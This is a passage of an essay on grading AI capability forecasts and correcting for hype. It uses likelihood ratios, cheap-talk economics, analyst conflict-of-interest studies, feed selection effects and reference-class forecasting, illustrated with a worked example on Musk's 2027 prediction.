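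- In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that an AI able to replace a lab's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of AI that could automate all office work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

The November revision rested mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' own model had put the chance of such a speed-up below 4%. Their model had therefore been too cautious, although critics accuse them of hype. But METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, so the new forecast depends on an uncertain number. Nobody can yet say that *AI 2027* was right, because most of its predictions are for dates that have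 not arrived.

### Sceptics' forecasts

Dated forecasts that AI will stall are harder to find than dated forecasts of AGI. Gary Marcus made one when he predicted that by the end of 2025 no system would solve more than four of the ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and jessicata judged him correct. He did worse on mathematics. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that AI made in 2026, and Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

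Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people at forecasting political events, and he suspected they were the wrong tool. By August 2026, he had changed his mind. He reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. He now works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the tournament's rankings are public. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained forecasters has held so far, because AI has only matched them, but it looks much less safe than it did.

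Sceptical forecasts about money have also failed. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, lists its 2024 prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as its worst recent miss. François Chollet suggested in 2025 that the AI bubble would burst in 2026, but in November investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Forrester (2025), a research firm, predicted that companies would delay a quarter of their planned 2026 AI spending until 2027, but nobody can check this until the year's accounts are in.

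The table separates what each person said about AI's abilities from the date and the effect on society.

| Forecast | Capability | Date | Social effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (2024): smarter than any human in 2025 | Not reached | Missed | None stated |
| *Situational Awareness* (2024): AGI by 2027 | Much of the expected progress so far | Open | AI revenue behind forecast |
| Altman (2025): agents join the workforce in 2025 | Reached mainly in programming | Too early for most work | Little change in companies' output that year |
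| Amodei (2025): AI writes 90% of code within six months | Right direction | Missed | None stated |
| *AI 2027* (2025): superintelligence in 2027 | About 75% of the predicted pace by July 2026 | Open | AI revenue ahead of forecast |
| Marcus (2025): at most four of ten tasks by the end of 2025 | Right | Right | None stated |
| Marcus (2025): Schmidt's forecast about mathematics is fantasy | Wrong | Wrong within 15 months | None stated |
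| de Neufville (2025): language models may be the wrong tool for forecasting | Right then, wrong a year later | None given | None stated |
| State of AI Report (2024): robot investment trails off | None stated | Missed | Wrong |
| Chollet (2025): the bubble bursts in 2026 | None stated | Not by early December | Wrong so far |

Ten hand-picked statements can't establish a success rate for either side. But three of the urgent forecasts have passed their dates, and none came true on time. The sceptics' two good judgments were about what AI could do in 2025, before the rapid progress of 2026.

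### The Erdős announcements

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten of Paul Erdős's problems that had been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He had marked problems "open" on his site when he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted the post, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing.

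The mistake was good evidence that people at OpenAI announced results before checking them, but poor evidence about whether AI would soon prove something new, because an eager executive was about as likely to make it with a weak model as with a strong one. A reader who had thought there was a 20% chance that AI would settle a well-known open problem within a year should have kept that estimate at about 20% after Weil's post.

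Seven months later, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. A reader who had reacted to the October mistake by cutting their estimate to 2% would have thought this a tenth as likely as a calmer reader did. Someone who had stopped listening altogether would also have missed the hundreds of open problems AI had solved by the following October.

OpenAI had the same commercial motive for both announcements, so a reader could not have used the motive to decide which one to believe. The difference was that outside mathematicians had checked the proof in May. A reader who waited for outside mathematicians to assess the claim each time would have rejected the first within days and accepted the second.

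### Why scorecards mislead

Verdicts on AI forecasts depend partly on which statements graders choose. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of what it calls the "loudest" predictions about AI, and only one had come true, the Olympiad gold medal, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Seven weeks later, Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI. The two disagree largely because the Ledger graded the loudest predictions, which are usually the boldest, while most of Todd's figures come from questions that hundreds of people had answered. jessicata found that most of the graded predictions about 2025 were too optimistic, but admits that people who expect little to happen seldom make notable predictions.

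Scorecards also leave out claims that are too vague to grade. Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* gave no date by which progress would stop and no test for whether it had. Labs' promises that AGI will benefit humanity can't be graded either. A person who gives a number and a date can be proved wrong, so a scorecard can make the most careful speakers look the least reliable.

A success rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The State of AI Report counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts, a success rate of 48%, or 57% counting partial hits as half. That would be excellent if the predicted events normally happened one time in ten, but poor if they normally happened nine times in ten. The report also grades its own forecasts, though it publishes the reasons for its grades and says the misses were mostly about timing.

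Deadlines that haven't passed yet cause a less obvious error. Suppose ten people predict AGI, one by the end of 2026, the next by the end of 2027, and so on to 2035, and it arrives in 2030. At the end of 2029, a scorecard of expired forecasts would show four, all wrong. A year later, the other six would all be right.

The forecasts about mathematics show the same problem. Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and jessicata graded the forecast false, though it was less than a year early. The researchers whose median date was 2054 were 28 years too late, but if forecasts were graded only after their deadlines passed, theirs would not be graded until 2054.

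## How a forecaster can correct for hype

The speaker's interests, the ranking of the feed and overconfidence may all distort an urgent claim about AI before it reaches a reader. A forecaster can correct for each with simple arithmetic, although some of the numbers have to be guesses. Researchers have measured similar distortions in stock tips, economic forecasts and building projects, and their results give some idea of how large the corrections should be.

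### Weighing a statement by its likelihood ratio

A forecaster starts with an estimate made before hearing the statement, turns it into odds, and multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Odds are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't, so a 20% chance gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability.

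In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will be able to do most office work within two years. The head of a lab then announces that it will. The forecaster thinks the lab head would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability rises to 27%.

Now suppose the same announcement comes from an independent tester, who would make it with probability 0.7 if it were true and 0.14 if it were false. The ratio is 5, which raises the probability that the announcement is true to 56%. The lab head is more likely than the tester to announce a real breakthrough, but is also over four times as likely to announce a false one.

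The probability of a false announcement is the hardest number to estimate, and it matters a great deal. If the lab head would make a false announcement with probability 0.8, the forecaster should move only to 22%, compared with 43% if that probability is 0.3. The best guide is how often the speaker has raised false alarms before.

In the same example, a statement against the speaker's interest counts for more. The probability that the lab head makes no announcement is 0.1 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. If the lab head is asked and declines to predict success within two years, the ratio is 0.25 and the forecaster's estimate falls from 20% to 6%. This is a drop of fourteen points, compared with the seven-point rise after the announcement.

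Reposts add almost no evidence that a claim is true. If five accounts repeat the lab head's announcement, a reader who multiplied the odds by 1.5 for the original and for each repost would reach 74%. But the five would have reposted it whether or not it was true, so each repost has a likelihood ratio of one and the probability should stay at 27%. A repost counts as further evidence only if the person checked the claim first. Six lab heads who make the same prediction separately provide more evidence than one announcement with five reposts, but less than six fully independent predictions would, because they read the same papers and talk to one another.

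### When talk is cheap

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener cannot check. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that how much a listener can learn from such statements depends on how far the two want the same thing. If a seller wants the customer to buy regardless of the product's quality, the seller's praise carries no information, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) explain in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* If the speaker's and listener's interests partly overlap, the speaker can convey only rough information.

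Suppose AGI will arrive sometime in the next 20 years, every date is equally likely, and only a lab head knows the right one. The lab head wants the public to expect it two years too early, which would bring in money without causing too much embarrassment later. If people believed the exact date the lab head announced, the lab head would subtract two years from the true one. People would learn to add the two years back, so the lab head would subtract four, and so on until the announced dates meant nothing.

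Suppose a lab head wants people to expect AGI two years too early. Listeners can still believe the lab head's vague messages, "soon" and "not soon". They take "soon" to mean within 14 years and expect AGI in about seven, the middle of that range. They take "not soon" to mean between 14 and 20 years and expect it in 17. A lab head who knows that the true answer is 14 years would like people to believe 12, which is equally far from seven and 17, so neither message is better. "Soon" brings listeners closer to the lab head's preferred date if the true answer is less than 14 years, and "not soon" does if it is more, so listeners can believe both. But if the lab head wanted people to be five or more years too early, "soon" would always be the best message and listeners would learn nothing from it.

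A listener should therefore take "two years" to mean something closer to "fairly soon" when the speaker has a stake in the answer. The theory does not apply when a false statement can hurt the speaker, as it can in a prospectus or a bet.

### Analysts who recommend their own clients

Stock analysts' recommendations show how much a commercial interest can distort advice. An investment bank earns fees by selling a company's shares to the public for the first time, and it also employs analysts who advise investors on whether to buy them. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) compared 112 "buy" recommendations from banks that had led the sale with 102 from other firms, all for American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. The table shows how the shares performed relative to those of companies of similar size.

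| Period | Recommended by the company's own bank | Recommended by another firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around the recommendation | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| A year from the recommendation | −5.3% | +13.1% |

A lack of skill can't explain the gap, because analysts at 12 of the 14 largest banks did better when recommending other banks' clients than their own. Investors seem to have been slightly suspicious, since shares rose less after a recommendation from the company's own bank, although chance could account for a difference that small. That difference was much smaller than the 18-point gap between the two groups a year later.

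Even so, 41% of the shares recommended by the company's own bank beat similar companies over the year, compared with 51% of the others. The conflict of interest made recommendations less reliable, but not worthless. The analysts may also have been sincere. Michaely and Womack point out that a company may choose the bank that thinks most highly of it, and that analysts can grow attached to a company they helped to sell.

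Professional investors already correct for hype in analysts' recommendations. Malmendier and Shanthikumar studied trading on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002, when only 4.5% of recommendations were negative. Large traders sold when analysts said "hold" and did nothing unusual when they said "buy". They bought only on a "strong buy", and only if the analyst's bank had not underwritten the company's shares. Small traders took the recommendations literally and lost money. The blog Overcoming Bias turned these findings into a half-joking guide for small investors, in which a "hold" from an analyst with a conflict of interest means to sell urgently.

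*Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) describes a test for distinguishing salesmanship from honest enthusiasm, which compares each analyst's recommendation of a company with the same analyst's forecast of its earnings. An honest enthusiast should be optimistic in both. But managers like a glowing recommendation paired with a low earnings forecast that the company can beat. Among analysts with a conflict of interest, those who gave the best recommendations made the lowest earnings forecasts, and the same individuals tended to do so year after year. A forecaster can likewise compare what an AI lab's leaders tell podcasters, regulators and shareholders, who want to hear different things.

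*Conflict or Credibility* defends the conflicted analysts, arguing that their research could pass on good inside information that companies were afraid to publish because investors might sue. Michaely and Womack's results count against this for the shares they studied, because better-informed recommendations should have outperformed those of other analysts. The balance may be different in AI, where experts have forecast capabilities more accurately than generalists. A forecaster can account for both knowledge and incentives in the likelihood ratio, since inside knowledge makes a speaker less likely to be wrong, while a financial stake makes them more likely to announce something untrue.

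### Correcting for what a feed leaves out

A feed can mislead readers even if nobody in it exaggerates. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people give honest and unbiased forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The average is 10 years and the standard deviation is 3 years. If the forecasts follow a bell curve, the earliest can be estimated from a simple formula:

expected earliest forecast = average − *k* × standard deviation

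The number *k* rises with the number of forecasters, from about 1.5 for ten to 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. With a hundred forecasters, the earliest forecast should be about 10 − 2.5 × 3, or 2.5 years. Even if nobody lied, a reader whose feed shows only the earliest forecast will think AGI is four times as close as the group does.

With a thousand people, the earliest forecast would be only three or four months away. The most alarming post therefore becomes more alarming as more people join the discussion, even if the evidence hasn't changed. Reading more posts from the same feed helps less than expected, because if the feed shows the ten earliest of the hundred forecasts, their average is still under five years away.

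To undo the selection, a forecaster can add *k* standard deviations back to the earliest forecast, which gives 10 years again in the example. But nobody knows exactly how many people could have posted a forecast or how widely they disagree, so it is better to find a survey that asked everyone in a group, including people who would never have posted a forecast.

Some people also choose to be outliers. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who all have the same information and whose employers reward them both for accuracy and for the publicity that goes to whoever turns out to be right. An economist who gives the same number as everyone else has to share that publicity, so he or she can benefit from giving a less likely number that few others have chosen.

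If forecasters care only about publicity, their public predictions are spread across the possible outcomes in proportion to the true probabilities. If 100 commentators all privately see a 5% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, about five of them will publicly predict it. If only two did, each could expect more fame than the commentators who predicted otherwise, and others would switch until that advantage disappeared. When a feed then promotes those five, a prediction that all 100 think is unlikely to come true looks like a serious school of thought.

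Laster and colleagues tested the model on 20 years of published forecasts of American economic growth. Forecasters who worked for themselves, and so needed publicity most, differed from the average forecast by 0.82 percentage points. Those at industrial companies, who mainly advised their own managers, differed by 0.37. The average forecast was more accurate than all but one of the 38 forecasters with long records. But the type of employer explained only about a tenth of the variation in how far forecasters strayed from the average.

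The outliers did not lean consistently towards high or low growth. A forecaster can therefore gain publicity by predicting either that AI will stall or that it will soon take over. Averaging many forecasts corrects for such showmanship, but not for a mistake that nearly everyone makes, such as underestimating what AI would do in mathematics in 2026.

### Stretching a deadline

A speaker who has given many deadlines leaves a record that a forecaster can use:

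corrected time = promised time × median of (actual time ÷ promised time)

The median is the middle value, so one very long delay won't distort it. The record has to include promises that are still unmet. In an invented example, the founder of a robotics company has made seven promises, each due in two years. Four came true, after 2, 3, 4 and 5 years. Three are still unmet after 6, 8 and 9 years.

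If the forecaster counts all seven promises, including the three still unmet, the median is 5 years, so the founder's next "two years" means five. Nobody knows how long the three unmet promises will take, but each will take more than five years, which is enough to find the median. Counting only the four that came true gives a median of 3.5 years and would turn "two years" into three and a half, but it leaves out the longest delays because they are not over.

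Promises that are not yet due are harder to count. If a founder made one last month and hasn't yet fulfilled it, the forecaster knows only that it takes at least a month, which is very little evidence of the founder's habits. Counting it as a failure would be unfair, and counting it as a one-month delay would make the founder look quick. Statisticians have methods for combining such incomplete records, but a forecaster with only a handful of promises can usually set the newest ones aside.

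The correction also assumes that the thing promised will happen eventually. If two of the founder's projects have been abandoned, the forecaster should assign some probability to it never happening. The multiplier should come from the speaker's own record where there is one, since deadlines set by lab leaders in general have slipped far less than Elon Musk's deadlines for self-driving cars.

### What planners add to their estimates

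Many speakers have no track record. People who plan roads and railways deal with this by looking at similar projects, a method called reference class forecasting. The UK Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* describes it as taking an "outside view", which means predicting how a plan will turn out from what happened to similar plans, instead of trying to list everything that might go wrong with it.

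The planner ranks the cost overruns of similar finished projects and decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a British railway for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. For roads, the figures were 15% and 32%.

The consultancy Oxford Global Projects (2020) collected far more data, including data on delays, for *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*. The last column of the table shows the overrun that 80% of projects did not exceed.

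| Delay beyond the planned schedule | Projects | Average | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, worldwide | 133 | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| IT, worldwide | 1,318 | 28% | 0% | 58% |
| IT, UK only | 36 | 78% | 51% | 140% |

Suppose a company promises a new AI system in 24 months. The worldwide IT figures give it an even chance of finishing on time and an 80% chance of finishing within 38 months. Adding the average overrun would give 31 months, which is longer than a typical project would take but still too short for anyone who needs a safe estimate. The British figures would give an even chance of finishing within 36 months and an 80% chance within 58. The choice of reference class therefore matters as much as the arithmetic, and 36 projects is a small sample.

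Oxford Global Projects earns money from this kind of work, which is a reason to be skeptical of its praise for the method. But it cites independent tests, including a study of 420 building projects in Turkey in which the method gave more accurate cost forecasts than conventional ones. It also admits that the method works only if the past projects are similar enough, and suggests 20 to 30 of them as a reasonable minimum. There aren't enough completed AGI projects to meet that minimum.

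The British finance ministry, HM Treasury, publishes standard adjustments for officials who have no data of their own. Its *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* adds 10% to 54% to the estimated duration of software and "leading edge" projects, and 10% to 200% to their estimated capital cost. Officials start with the higher figure, which is the average overrun in past projects at the same stage of planning, and reduce it as they deal with the causes. Under the current rules, in *The Green Book 2026*, organisations should use their own past forecasting errors if they have measured them.

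These adjustments are probably too small for promises about AI. Adding 54% to Simon and Newell's ten-year forecast for a computer chess champion would have given about 15 years, but it took 40. Famous failures exaggerate the usual delay. Even so, officials planning a hospital's computer system know that such a system can be built. The Treasury's figures are therefore more useful for a company's promise to deliver a particular product than for a forecast of superintelligence.

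### How corrections go wrong

A forecaster can easily correct for the same problem twice. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* shows how to avoid this with a hypothetical project. Officials estimate that the project will cost £100 million and add £66 million to correct for optimism. They then identify a specific risk that would cost £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. Because the £66 million already allowed for risks of this kind, they reduce it by £30 million, to £36 million.

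The usual mistake with AI claims is to discount for the speaker's motive twice, first in the likelihood ratio and then again afterwards. The lab head's announcement moved the forecaster only from 20% to 27% because the forecaster had already allowed for the lab head's interest in making it. A forecaster who then halves the result because "a chief executive would say that" ends up at about 14%, which is lower than the starting 20% even though the announcement was weak evidence in favour of the claim.

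Another mistake is to apply one discount to the capability, the date and the effect on society. Suppose a founder says AI will be able to do all office work by 2028 and that most office staff will then be unemployed. In this invented example, a careful forecaster sees a 90% chance that AI will eventually be able to do the work and a 40% chance that, if so, it will be by 2028, which gives a 36% chance of the capability arriving on time. The forecaster sees only a 10% chance that mass unemployment would follow so quickly, so the whole prediction has a 3.6% chance. Applying 36% to every part of the claim would far underestimate the chance that AI will ever be able to do the work, and would overestimate the chance of mass unemployment tenfold. A reader who instead applied 4% to every part, because the unemployment claim seemed absurd, would be unprepared for the technology.

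Sceptics' claims need the same correction for incentives as salesmen's. Suppose a columnist whose readers enjoy attacks on AI calls the lab head's claim hype. The columnist would do so with probability 0.95 if the claim were false and 0.8 if it were true, so the likelihood ratio is 0.84, which lowers a 20% estimate only to 17%. The same columnist might admit that the claim looks right with probability 0.2 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. That admission would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the 20% estimate to 50%.

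A worthless claim has a likelihood ratio of one, meaning it is equally likely to be made whether or not the predicted event will happen, so it leaves a 20% estimate at 20%. People who treat "it is hype" as if it meant "it won't happen" mistakenly lower the estimate towards zero.

These mistakes matter most when being late is worse than being early. Preparing for something is worthwhile if its probability multiplied by the loss from being unprepared is greater than the cost of preparing. In a last invented example, preparing for a new kind of AI would cost a firm £1 million, and being caught unprepared would cost it £6 million. The firm should prepare if the probability is above one in six, or about 17%. The table shows the average cost of each mistake when it leads the firm to do nothing.

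| Mistake | Sound estimate | Mistaken estimate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting a motive twice | 27% | 14% | £640,000 |
| Dismissing the capability along with the social effect | 36% | 4% | £1,160,000 |
| Taking a professional sceptic at face value | 17% | About 0% | £40,000 |
| Treating hype as evidence of absence | 20% | About 0% | £200,000 |

Believing hype can also waste money. If the sound estimate were 4% and the firm prepared anyway, it would lose about £780,000 on average. But it could never lose more than the £1 million it spent, while a firm that wrongly did nothing could end up £5 million worse off. This reasoning can justify any expense, though, if the imagined loss is large enough, and the same money might protect the firm better against something else.

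### Musk's forecast for 2027

Early in 2026, Elon Musk told Laurence Fink that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2027 at the latest. A forecaster can make this claim checkable by using the Forecasting Research Institute's strict definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals. That is probably easier than outperforming everyone, so using this definition favours Musk.

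The forecaster next needs an estimate that doesn't depend on him. In the spring of 2026, the institute's expert panel gave answers that imply about a 20% chance that AI able to automate all office work will exist by 2039, and so perhaps a 3% chance by the end of 2027. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance by the end of 2027 at between 35% and 65%, or about 50%. A forecaster who gives the large panel three times as much weight as the small team gets about 15%. One who weights them equally, because the panel answered before that autumn's results, gets about 27%.

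Musk's statement barely changes either number. He had already predicted much the same thing for 2025 and then for 2026, so the probability that he would make his latest forecast is perhaps 0.95 if it is true and 0.9 if it is false. The ratio is 1.06, which raises an estimate of 15% to 16%. Reposts of the clip don't raise it further. If he had instead said it would take ten years, with probabilities of perhaps 0.05 and 0.1 in the same two cases, the estimate would have fallen to 8%.

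Musk's habit of missing deadlines is no reason to lower the 16% further, because the estimate did not start from his date and the 0.9 already includes his record. The forecaster's choice between the panel and Lifland's team affects the estimate about twelve times as much as anything Musk said.

Listeners who took him to mean that office jobs would disappear also need to estimate how likely that is if the AI exists. If the chance that most of those jobs would be gone by the end of 2027 is 10% even with the AI in existence by then, the overall probability of losing them by that date is under 2%.

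A firm that would lose six times the cost of preparing should act once the probability reaches 17%, so at 16% it can barely justify waiting and looking for cheap precautions. A firm that would lose ten times the cost should act at 10%, so it should already have started, and both firms would have made the same decision if Musk had said nothing.
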